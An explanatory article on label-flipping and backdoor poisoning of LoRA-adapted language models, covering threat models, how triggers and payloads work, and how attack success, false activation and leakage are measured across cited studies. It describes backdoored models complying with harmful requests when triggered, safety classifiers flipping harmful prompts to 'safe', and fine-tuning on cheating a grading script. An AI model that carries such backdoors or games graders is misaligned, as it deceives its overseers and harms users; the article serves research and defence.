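# Label-flipping attacks on LoRA fine-tuning and their spread to other domains

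## What are LoRA fine-tuning, label flipping and a backdoor?

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker replaces the correct labels of some training examples with wrong ones but leaves the inputs unchanged, so that a hostile review is labelled "positive" or a harmful gene variant "harmless". LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used way to adapt a large model to a new task by training a small add-on instead of the model itself. LoRA fine-tuning is exposed to label flipping because people who adapt models often use data, or finished add-ons, from strangers. A model trained on flipped labels may get worse at its task. It may also acquire a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. In either case, the damage may be limited to the kind of input the attacker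 targeted, or it may appear on other kinds.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Pretraining sets most of the values of a language model's weights. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to annotate the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

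Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset assembled for a particular purpose. The data are usually supervised, meaning that each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, the answer the model should give. For a model that sorts reviews, $x$ is the review and $y$ is "positive" or "negative". Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. For a classifier, the loss on one example is typically $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which shrinks as the model gives the label a higher probability. This loss depends on the label even when the label is wrong, so if someone changes $y$ from "negative" to "positive", the same training teaches the model the wrong answer as effectively as it would have taught the right one.

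### How LoRA works

In full fine-tuning, all the weights may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, objected to the cost: each new task leaves its owner with another complete copy of the model, and a copy of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. Their alternative starts from the fact that most of the weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable update to it:

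$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$, the layer outputs $W_0x + BAx$. In the second term, $A$ maps $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to the full output width $d$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model is identical to the pretrained one.

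*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains per matrix as the rank times the combined number of inputs and outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix would train 16,777,216, which is 128 times as many. The reduction over a whole model can be much larger, since LoRA's user may leave many matrices without any update. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 and cut the storage needed per task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

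That small file is the adapter. Its owner can merge it into the model by adding $BA$ to $W_0$, subtract $BA$ again to switch to another adapter, or publish the file.

Freezing $W_0$ keeps its stored values unchanged but doesn't protect the model's behaviour from poisoning, because the model computes with the sum of $W_0$ and the learned update. The model also adds $BAx$ for every input $x$, whatever its topic, so an update learned from hotel reviews can affect how the model handles other text. Training may produce an update for which $BAx$ stays close to zero on other inputs, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

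A low rank might offer some protection against poisoning, because the legitimate task and the poisoned one have to share the same $r$ numbers, but it is hard to say in advance how much. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, and a simple malicious rule may not need a higher rank than a legitimate task does.

### Three kinds of label flipping

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides such attacks by whether the adversary changes the labels, the inputs, or both. Label flipping, strictly speaking, changes only the labels, and its effect depends heavily on which labels the attacker picks.

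Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 customer reviews, 1,000 of them about hotels, and an attacker can flip 500 labels. The poisoning rate is 5% of the whole dataset, whichever 500 the attacker flips.

**Random flips** fall anywhere in the dataset. Nothing in a review predicts whether its label is wrong, so the model has no false rule to learn. If 5% of labels are flipped, a learner with unlimited data would give the true label a probability of 95% and still choose it every time. Random flips do damage when data is limited or when the model memorises individual wrong labels. NIST notes that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a model's overall performance.

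**Flips confined to one domain** all fall on, say, the hotel reviews. Half of the hotel labels are now wrong, so those labels carry no information. If more than half are wrong, the rule that best fits the data is to reverse the verdict whenever the review is about a hotel. NIST describes attacks on a whole group of similar inputs as subpopulation poisoning, and the number of poisoned samples they need is proportional to the size of the group, so attacking a small group needs few.

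**Flips tied to a trigger** depend on some feature of the input. The attacker finds the reviews that contain a certain phrase and labels them all "positive". The phrase is the trigger and "positive" is the payload. If the model learns this association, it has a backdoor, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares to a learned "conditional instruction" that stays dormant until the trigger appears. Tests on ordinary data without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor, so researchers separately measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload.

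Many backdoor studies involve more than strict label flipping, because the attacker also adds the trigger to the inputs. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues classify most backdoor attacks as changes to both inputs and labels, though they cite one method, FLIP, that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

The line between a domain and a trigger is not sharp either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that the triggers in published work have grown from single tokens to long templates, themes and even cues in another language, and they suggest treating any conditional pattern as a trigger. On that view, labeling every hotel review "positive" could be described as attacking a domain or as building a backdoor with hotels as its trigger. One way to tell them apart is by who supplies the signal. In NIST's account, a backdoor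 attacker must control the test inputs as well as the training data, in order to insert the trigger. An attacker targeting hotel reviews doesn't need to control the test inputs, because ordinary customers already write about hotels.

In clean-label poisoning, by contrast, the attacker manipulates the inputs and leaves every label correct. NIST considers this realistic in malware detection because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software outside the attacker's control assigns the label. In one technique, feature collision, the attacker adjusts an input until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a chosen target from another class. Training on the adjusted input with its true label then makes the network more likely to misclassify the target as the input's class. A reviewer who compares each input with its label can catch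 a flipped label but will find no error in a clean-label attack.

### What counts as a label when a model writes text

When a language model serves as a classifier, the label is a word that names a class. Flipping the label replaces that word with the name of another class, as with the hotel reviews.

The label may also be a preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the marked ones come out ahead, and the language model then trains towards high scores. The reward model usually learns by increasing

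$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Reversing the annotator's mark exchanges the two responses and so reverses the sign of the difference. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats this as the analogue of classic label flipping, with a different structure because the data come in pairs. The attacker is also more constrained than it may seem. Both responses already exist, so a flip can promote a bad one only if the pair happens to contain it.

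In instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good answer, and the label is the entire response. Hu and colleagues write the training objective as a sum over every token of the target text, $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The response takes the place that the class word has in a classifier. Keeping the instruction but substituting another response is therefore related to label flipping, but it is a stronger intervention. Flipping a two-class label changes one target to its only wrong value, while substituting a 300-token response corrupts up to 300 targets with text the attacker chooses.

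*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction tuning, illustrates the difference in scale. It adds 10 poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones, about 1% of the examples. The poisoned pairs contain roughly 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens, or 1.8%. Another language model wrote and polished each poisoned response so that the planted content would read naturally. An attack like this gives little indication of how many flipped class labels would have a comparable effect.

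Some training data have no separate label. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted a backdoor in a LoRA-adapted version of Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA one letter at a time, by writing a trigger and a fixed continuation into raw training sequences. The same paper includes a true label-flipping experiment, but the flipped labels trained a separate, simple classifier on the outputs of a frozen Evo 2 with no adapter, so the two experiments together do not test label flipping under LoRA.

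### Who could alter the labels

The most direct way to poison training data is through an annotator. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes one who deliberately marks the worse of two responses as the better. Attackers can also submit corrupted records to public databases. Koilakos and colleagues point out that the big genetic repositories rely on community submissions and put throughput ahead of resistance to attack, and that a corrupted DNA record, unlike a corrupted sentence, looks normal to a human reader. Sun and colleagues consider a similar risk, in which practitioners download shared datasets without checking them from sites such as Hugging Face, where people exchange models and data.

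An attacker who publishes an adapter doesn't need to handle anyone else's data. Li and colleagues list this as a separate form of access, in which the attacker privately trains a backdoored adapter, releases it, and waits for others to download it and merge it into their models. They describe the open sharing of adapters as common. Anyone who downloads one gets the finished weights and has no labels to inspect.

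NIST classes label flipping as a "black-box" attack, while Abbas and colleagues describe it as typically "white-box". The difference is mostly in how they use the terms. Abbas and colleagues are referring to the attacker's need to be able to change some of the labels. The attacker does not need to know the model's weights or design.

Attackers have already used model-sharing sites to distribute malware. In November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access trojan at the end of the model files. It later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, to make the model print the command that unpacks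 the trojan. The word "victims" in the title overstates the finding, because a download is not an infection. The attack did not involve label flipping, since the malware was in the files themselves.

The case shows that strangers upload hostile models and that other people download them. It can't be used to estimate how many poisoned models are in circulation, because a model with a learned backdoor need not contain any malicious code. Security companies now treat learned backdoors as part of the same supply-chain problem. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let attackers run code on a victim's machine, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) deals specifically with adapters.

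### What "domain" means

Whether poison spreads from one domain to another depends on what a domain is, and researchers use the word for quite different things.

In *PoisonForge*, a domain is a task. The attacker targets one kind of request, such as writing a poem from a title, and leakage means that the attacker's chosen word (a country or a year, for example) appears in answers to other kinds of request. Elsewhere, a domain is a subject, as when a developer trains a model on wrong answers about medicine and then asks it about something else. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the domain is a dialect. They paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic responses and compared the model's later behaviour on the same content in Standard American English, so the dialect was both the target and the trigger.

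Koilakos and colleagues use "domain" in the biological sense, meaning a region of a protein. Their label-flipping experiment concerns BRCA1, a gene in which certain variants sharply raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They flipped the labels of variants in the protein's BRCT domain, left the labels in its RING domain unchanged, and looked at how well the classifier did on each.

Some of these domains are much more closely related than others. BRCT and RING are parts of a single protein, and one classifier predicts the same property for both. Writing a poem and answering a factual question have much less in common, so a small amount of leakage between those tasks can't be compared directly with a small amount between BRCT and RING. The poisoning rate also depends on whether it is calculated for the targeted domain or the whole dataset. When Koilakos and colleagues flipped every BRCT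 label, they poisoned 100% of the targeted domain and about 48% of the whole dataset (1,736 of 3,644 variants).

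## How are damage, backdoors and leakage measured?

The simplest measure of damage is accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right. But a classifier that has learned a flipped rule scores well against flipped labels, so someone who takes training and test data from the same corrupted database may not notice the damage. In their BRCA1 experiment, Koilakos and colleagues trained on the flipped labels but scored every prediction against the original labels, which came from laboratory measurements.

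Accuracy is also misleading when one class is much larger than the other. Of the 3,644 BRCA1 variants, 2,821 leave the protein working, so a classifier that called every variant harmless would be 77% accurate while missing every harmful one.

### AUROC

AUROC avoids this problem by looking at how a classifier ranks inputs. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs:

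| Ranking | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Chance | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 9 ties, worth 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

The only mistake in the first row is that the positive at 0.4 ranks below the negative at 0.7. The last row exchanges the two groups' scores. A classifier like that still separates the classes well but has them the wrong way round, which is what one would expect if it had learned from flipped labels. (With only six examples it could also be bad luck: a random ranking does this badly one time in ten.)

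AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If poisoning halved every score in the first row, the order and the AUROC of 0.89 would stay the same, but a clinic that flagged variants scoring above 0.5 would no longer flag any.

### Attack success and its baseline

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, including inputs for which a model without a backdoor would give the same answer. This matters for some results in *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B, an open-weight chat model, to respond to a single trigger word. The attack success rate was 51.5% on film reviews with two classes, 27.4% on news stories with four classes and 7.9% on encyclopedia entries with 14. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the classes, 50%,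 25% and 7.1% of them already belong to the target class, and a model with no backdoor would score about that much by answering correctly. The sizes of the test sets fit an even split. For false triggers, Liu and colleagues used 200, 600 and 1,300 inputs instead of 400, 800 and 1,400, which is exactly what remains after removing one class. The attack on film reviews therefore probably didn't work at all.

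One remedy is to leave out test inputs whose true label is the target. Another is to run a clean model on the same triggered inputs and subtract its success rate. The second remedy also deals with triggers whose meaning could itself prompt the target output. In one of the benchmark's code-writing attacks, the trigger was an explicit instruction to insert the payload into the program, and the success rate on Llama-2-7B was 96.4%. A clean model that follows instructions might well insert the payload too.

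A third comparison is between the same poisoned model's behavior with and without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, reports rates for both. Gemma-3-12B with its strongest refusal backdoor complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points.

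Even a large gap between results with and without the trigger may not be enough to establish a backdoor. The strongest backdoor in Hughes and colleagues' Qwen3-4B safety classifiers made the model call harmful prompts "safe" 100% of the time with the trigger and 1% without it. But when they inserted random strings into the prompts of a classifier of this kind, 97% of the strings also flipped the label, so almost any added text had the effect of a trigger.

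### Untriggered inputs and false triggers

Researchers usually report accuracy on untriggered inputs next to attack success, to show that the model otherwise works. Readers need both figures to interpret a result. On a two-class spam dataset, one attack on Llama-2-13B in Liu and colleagues' benchmark had a success rate of 100% and an untriggered accuracy of 50%. If the two classes were equally common, a model that labelled every message legitimate, with or without the trigger, would get the same scores.

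High accuracy on untriggered inputs shows that the model can still do the task, but not that the backdoor needs its exact trigger, because ordinary test inputs rarely contain anything like it. To test this, researchers measure a false activation rate, the share of inputs with a wrong or incomplete trigger that still produce the payload. On a hate-speech task with Llama-2-7B, the same type of attack, which uses one trigger word in the instruction and another in the input, had 92.5% accuracy without the trigger and 100% attack success with it, but its false activation rate was 99%.

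This measure depends on which false triggers the tester tries. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, at rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried only unrelated words could easily have missed this.

### Scoring generated output

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

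$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity on unseen real text is a sign of damage. But when a model scores its own output, a backdoor can lower perplexity. Koilakos and colleagues' backdoor makes a DNA model write a long run of the letter A after a trigger. The median perplexity of what the model wrote after the trigger fell from 2.83 to nearly 1, because the model had become almost certain of each next letter. Perplexity measures this certainty and not the quality of the output. The clean version of GENERator, the other DNA model they studied, also gave low perplexity to its own natural-looking sequences.

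Exact-payload match is much stricter. Koilakos and colleagues count a DNA output as an activation only if all 520 letters are A, which ordinary DNA will practically never satisfy. But a near miss counts as a complete failure. If a model wrote each letter correctly with 99% probability, independently of the others, only $0.99^{520}$, or about 0.5%, of its outputs would match. At 99.9% per letter, 59% would. Koilakos and colleagues therefore also report the proportions of the four DNA letters, which reveal partial copies of the payload. Exact matching can similarly miss refusals in text, because a model trained to give one fixed refusal may refuse in other words.

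When the payload is an attitude, there is no fixed string to match, and researchers usually have a second language model judge the output. One of Hughes and colleagues' attacks makes a model hostile to Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labels each answer's sentiment towards him as negative, neutral or positive, or as "NA" if the answer doesn't discuss him. The attack success rate is

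$$\frac{\text{negative}}{\text{negative} + \text{neutral} + \text{positive}}$$

Suppose 60 answers include 30 negative ones, 10 neutral ones and 20 that never discuss Musk. The rate leaves out those 20, so it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Counting all the answers would give 50%. This is a reasonable way to measure how the model talks about him, but it hides how often he comes up. Three negative answers, one neutral answer and 56 marked "NA" would also give 75%, based on only four answers.

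By design, the judge doesn't count hostility towards anyone else. General gloominess therefore doesn't count as a successful attack, but the score also can't detect whether the negative tone leaks to other people. Judges also make mistakes. Hughes and colleagues apply the same judge to triggered and untriggered answers, so errors that are equally common in both should largely cancel, but they could still obscure an effect of one or two percentage points.

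### Leakage and its controls

Leakage is a change outside the targeted domain, and measuring it properly takes four results: those of the poisoned model and a clean one, inside the domain and outside it. For any measure $M$,

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = M_{\text{in}}^{\text{poisoned}} - M_{\text{in}}^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} = M_{\text{out}}^{\text{poisoned}} - M_{\text{out}}^{\text{clean}}$$

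The leakage is $\Delta_{\text{out}}$, and the difference between the differences, $\Delta_{\text{out}} - \Delta_{\text{in}}$, shows how selective the attack was.

Suppose an attacker flips the labels of hotel reviews. The clean model classifies 92% of hotel reviews and 90% of restaurant reviews correctly, and the poisoned model 60% and 86%. Then $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is −32 points and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is −4, so the damage leaked to restaurants but was 28 points larger on hotels. The poisoned model's scores alone wouldn't show that accuracy on restaurants had fallen. The gap between the two changes isn't enough by itself either, because a gap of zero could mean that the poison did nothing or that it did equal damage to both domains.

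The clean model should be a fine-tune with the same settings, because training on clean hotel reviews may also change how a model handles restaurants. Hughes and colleagues train such a control for every configuration, using the same data without the poisoned examples. It is a close match, though it sees up to 10% fewer examples. Koilakos and colleagues describe a weaker control for their DNA backdoor. They set the adapter's update to zero, which restores the pretrained model, so the comparison mixes the effect of the poison with all the other effects of fine-tuning. Their run with the least poison never produced the payload, which partly makes up for this.

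Results also need a breakdown by domain, because averages can hide leakage. Across four general benchmarks, Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models were on average within about 2.5% of the clean ones, but the change was as large as 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Attacks on refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score while attacks on sentiment raised it, so averaging over the attacks would also hide some of the change. The AUROC for a whole dataset isn't an average of the AUROCs for its domains, because it also compares positives in one domain with negatives in another. Koilakos and colleagues' clean classifier scored 0.849 on each of the BRCT and RING domains, but 0.886 on the full dataset, which includes variants from outside both.

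Another useful control is to swap the poisoned domain. If flipping BRCT labels hurts BRCT more than RING, BRCT variants may just be harder to learn from bad data. Koilakos and colleagues therefore flipped the RING labels in a separate run. If the worst damage moves to RING, BRCT's difficulty can't fully explain the first result. Ideally the two attacks would flip the same number of labels, but RING has only 795 variants, less than half as many as BRCT.

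Repeating an experiment with several random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Koilakos and colleagues used 10 seeds for each poisoning rate, and each seed selected different variants to flip. When they flipped every label in a domain, all the runs had the same flipped labels, so close agreement between those runs is weak evidence about how the same attack would do on another dataset.

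### Poisoning rates

The training set for the DNA backdoor contained 50,000 stretches of DNA, of which 17,196 overlapped a site where the protein CTCF binds. Koilakos and colleagues poisoned only those stretches. Poisoning 10% of them meant altering 1,720, or 3.44% of the training set. The 3.44% figure is the better measure of how much of the dataset an attacker would have to control, and the 10% figure is the better measure of how common poison was among the examples that resembled the target.

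Even with a clear denominator, a higher rate doesn't always mean a stronger attack. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, all with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

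Clarke and colleagues explain this by whether the training data lets the model distinguish the task from the special prompt. In the poisoned data, the two always occur together, and training tends to attach the bad behaviour to the task. Adding clean examples of a similar task without the special prompt attaches the behaviour to the prompt instead, making it a trigger. The number of poisoned examples and the nature of the clean ones can therefore matter as much as the poisoning rate.

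### What a zero can prove

Koilakos and colleagues also tested the DNA backdoor on 50 prompts without the trigger. They drew 10 continuations from each and found the payload in none of the 500. The true activation rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the outputs are independent, the probability of seeing no activations in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

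$$1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%, \qquad 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

The first bound, 0.6%, holds if all 500 outputs are independent, but ten continuations of the same prompt have a lot in common. If a few prompts almost always trigger the payload and the rest never do, repeating each prompt adds hardly any information and the effective sample size is 50. The appropriate bound is probably between 0.6% and 6%. Neither bound applies to other kinds of prompts, and all the prompts tested came from two chromosomes.

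A near-zero attack success rate may also rise if the model is trained further. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning to teach models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. Attack success after fine-tuning was between 0% and 0.2%. Later reinforcement learning, with data and rewards that the attacker had not touched, raised it to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training. The tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the model's own attempts.

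### Why multiple-choice tests can miss damage

Researchers often look for wider damage with multiple-choice tests, which are easy to run and score. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) points out that the score depends on how the model ranks the candidate answers. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the first is correct. After some damage, it gives them 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%, with the remaining 92% on irrelevant tokens. The test marks the model correct both times, but if the damaged model were generating text freely, it would usually go wrong at the first token and then continue from that mistake.

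In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that activation steering does to written answers. They were trying to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), another steering study from that month, gives an example of such damage. In 12 of its 288 sets of matched answers, at least one answer had still not ended after 4,096 tokens. A test with two options can't reveal this failure, and the judge's scores couldn't either, because the researchers removed those sets before judging.

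Neither study measured the effects of poisoned fine-tuning, which may do a different kind of damage from steering. But the benchmarks Hughes and colleagues use to check their models' general abilities also score accuracy on set questions, so a 2.5% change in those scores doesn't rule out a larger change in what the models write.

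## How far do randomly flipped labels lower accuracy, and does LoRA make it worse?

With two classes, random flips don't change the best answer until half the labels are wrong. Suppose an input is truly positive with probability $p$, and an attacker flips each label with probability $e$, whatever the input. A label in the training set is then positive either because it started positive and survived, or because it started negative and the attacker flipped it:

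$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. If $e$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. For example, at $e = 0.2$, an input with $p = 0.9$ has $q = 0.74$, so "positive" is still the right choice. A classifier that learned $q$ perfectly would therefore make the same decisions as one that learned $p$.

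It would be less confident, though. With 20% of labels flipped, $q$ never exceeds 0.8, so a system that acts only on predictions above 0.8 would never act.

If each flipped label goes to a random other class, the wrong labels spread out, so the true class remains the most common label for a clear-cut input until the flip rate reaches $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This limit rises with the number of classes and is 80% for five. If all the flipped labels of a class go to the same wrong class (pairwise flips), the limit is again 50%.

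Flipping labels in only one direction does change the best answer for some inputs. Suppose the attacker relabels 30% of the positive examples as negative and leaves the negative ones alone. Then $q = 0.7p$, which is above one half only when $p$ is above $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$. Inputs with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.71 are now classified as negative, and more data won't help. If half the examples are positive, this attack alters 15% of the dataset. Flipping 30% of all labels at random alters twice as many labels but leaves the cutoff at $p = 0.5$.

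### Limited data and memorisation

Random flips lower accuracy because no classifier learns $q$ perfectly. For example, a classifier might label each review by majority vote among the labels of the five most similar training reviews, all with $p = 0.9$. With clean labels, the vote goes the wrong way about 1% of the time. This rises to 11% with 20% flips and 35% with 40% flips. With 40% flips but 101 similar reviews instead of five, the vote would go the wrong way about 5% of the time.

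A large network can also memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, because it has enough weights to fit them all. A new input that resembles a mislabelled example may then get that example's label. In the extreme case, a classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. Even if that example's true class always matched the input's, accuracy would be only about 80% with 20% of labels flipped and 60% with 40% flipped.

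Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, measured how much randomly flipped labels lower accuracy under LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model, on several classification tasks and averaged the results over five seeds. The flip rates in the table are shares of the whole training set.

| Task | Classes | Training examples | Accuracy, clean labels | 20% random flips | 40% random flips | 40% pairwise flips |
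|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 2 | 5,099 | 97.0% | 86.4% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 4,952 | 98.6% | 95.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum topics) | 20 | 9,051 | 88.1% | 83.9% | 72.8% | 63.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 112,400 | 96.2% | 91.5% | 88.4% | 88.9% |

The SST-2 scores are not far above the 80% and 60% of the copying classifier, so the model had probably memorised many of the wrong labels. (With two classes, random and pairwise flips are the same thing. The gap of 1.3 points between the last two SST-2 figures gives some idea of how much these results vary by chance.)

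AG News lost much less than SST-2 under pairwise flips, although both tasks then had 60% right labels and 40% wrong ones of a single kind. Having 22 times as much data probably helped AG News, as in the voting example. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because TREC had slightly fewer examples than SST-2 and lost only 11 points under the same flips, against 31 for SST-2. TREC's question types may just be easier to tell apart than SST-2's positive and negative reviews.

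One further result doesn't fit the derivation. With 60% pairwise flips on TREC, most examples of each class are labelled as the next class, so a model that learned these labels should be wrong almost every time. Yuan and colleagues' model was still right 56.2% of the time. They chose training settings by accuracy on a clean development set, which may have favoured runs that had not yet learned the flipped labels.

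That explanation relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues tracked the same base model during training and found that it fitted the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones gradually afterwards. Correct labels are consistent with each other, so learning one helps the model learn many more, whereas it has to learn each random wrong label separately.

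Yuan and colleagues' proposed remedy, DeLoRA, uses this order. It trains two adapters together, allowing one to change mostly early in training and the other mostly late. If the late adapter fits an example's label better than the early one, DeLoRA treats the label as wrong. GPT-4o then relabels those examples, and a new classifier is trained on the result. On SST-2 with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 95.8%. Some of the gain came from GPT-4o's outside knowledge, since it scored 91.5% on the task by itself.

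### Evidence that LoRA is more vulnerable

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model from Google. They used six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, with rank-8 adapters and five random seeds. Under random flips, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank reduced the loss. The paper plots accuracy against the flip rate but doesn't tabulate the values, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

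Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a way of describing how training on one example changes a network's output on another. For a single layer, it can be worked out by hand. Let $x'$ be a training example, $x$ some other input, and $g$ the direction in which the layer's output should change to reduce the loss on $x'$. In full fine-tuning, one step of size $\gamma$ adds $\gamma\, g x'^{\top}$ to the weights, so the output for $x$ changes by

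$$\gamma\, g\,(x'^{\top} x)$$

The more $x$ resembles $x'$, the more it is affected. In LoRA, the matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the first step changes only $B$, by $\gamma\, g (Ax')^{\top}$. The output for $x$ changes by

$$\gamma\, g\,(x'^{\top} A^{\top}A\, x)$$

The only difference is the matrix $A^{\top}A$ in the middle. Because $A$ has only $r$ rows, this matrix keeps only $r$ of the $k$ possible directions. With the usual random starting values, it also shrinks those to about a third of their strength. With 1,024 inputs and a rank of 8, the first step can therefore use only eight of the 1,024 directions, at reduced strength.

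In the idealised theory, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so this restriction would be permanent. In the slides for their conference talk, Liang and colleagues summarise the kernel with "information bits", which measure how much the network can take in, and Rényi entropy, which depends on how widely that capacity is spread. Both are at least as large for full fine-tuning as for LoRA. They conclude that LoRA is safer against backdoors because it has less room for one, but more vulnerable to random flips because it is less able to fit clean and poisoned examples together.

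The mathematics supports the claim that LoRA is more restricted. That this restriction makes random flips more harmful is an interpretation, and the opposite is about as plausible, because a model with little spare capacity might fit the common pattern without fitting the exceptions. The kernel can't be used to tell which is right, because it is computed from the inputs and the network. Flipping a label changes the error that training reduces, but not the kernel.

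The theory also predicts that robustness depends on the size of $A$'s random starting values as well as the rank, but Liang and colleagues found no obvious relationship between this size and robustness under random flips. They concede in the slides that real LoRA training doesn't strictly follow the kernel theory. The formula above shows one reason: after the first step $B$ is no longer zero, so $A$ starts to change too, and the adapter can move in directions it couldn't use at the start.

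### The backdoor results

Liang and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors, where LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning and a higher rank made it less robust. *LoRA Security*, a plain-language summary of the work, explains this by saying that backdoors are "inherently high-rank signals" which a low-rank update weakens. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a rule that links one phrase to one class needs only one input direction and one output direction, and a rank-one update can supply both. The summary also says that a higher rank helps, but omits that this was true for random flips and not for backdoors.

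The same paper includes a small backdoor test on a more recent model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. The percentages in its table correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 99, and LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by two to six prompts, or about 2 to 6 percentage points. If both success rates were near 90% and the two sets of outputs were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to eight prompts. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to reliably rule out chance. In the most favourable case, the models disagree on only six prompts, and chance would make all six favour the same method about 3% of the time. With two prompts, that would happen half the time. The BERT-large results are better evidence that LoRA resists backdoors, but it isn't clear that they carry over to larger models.

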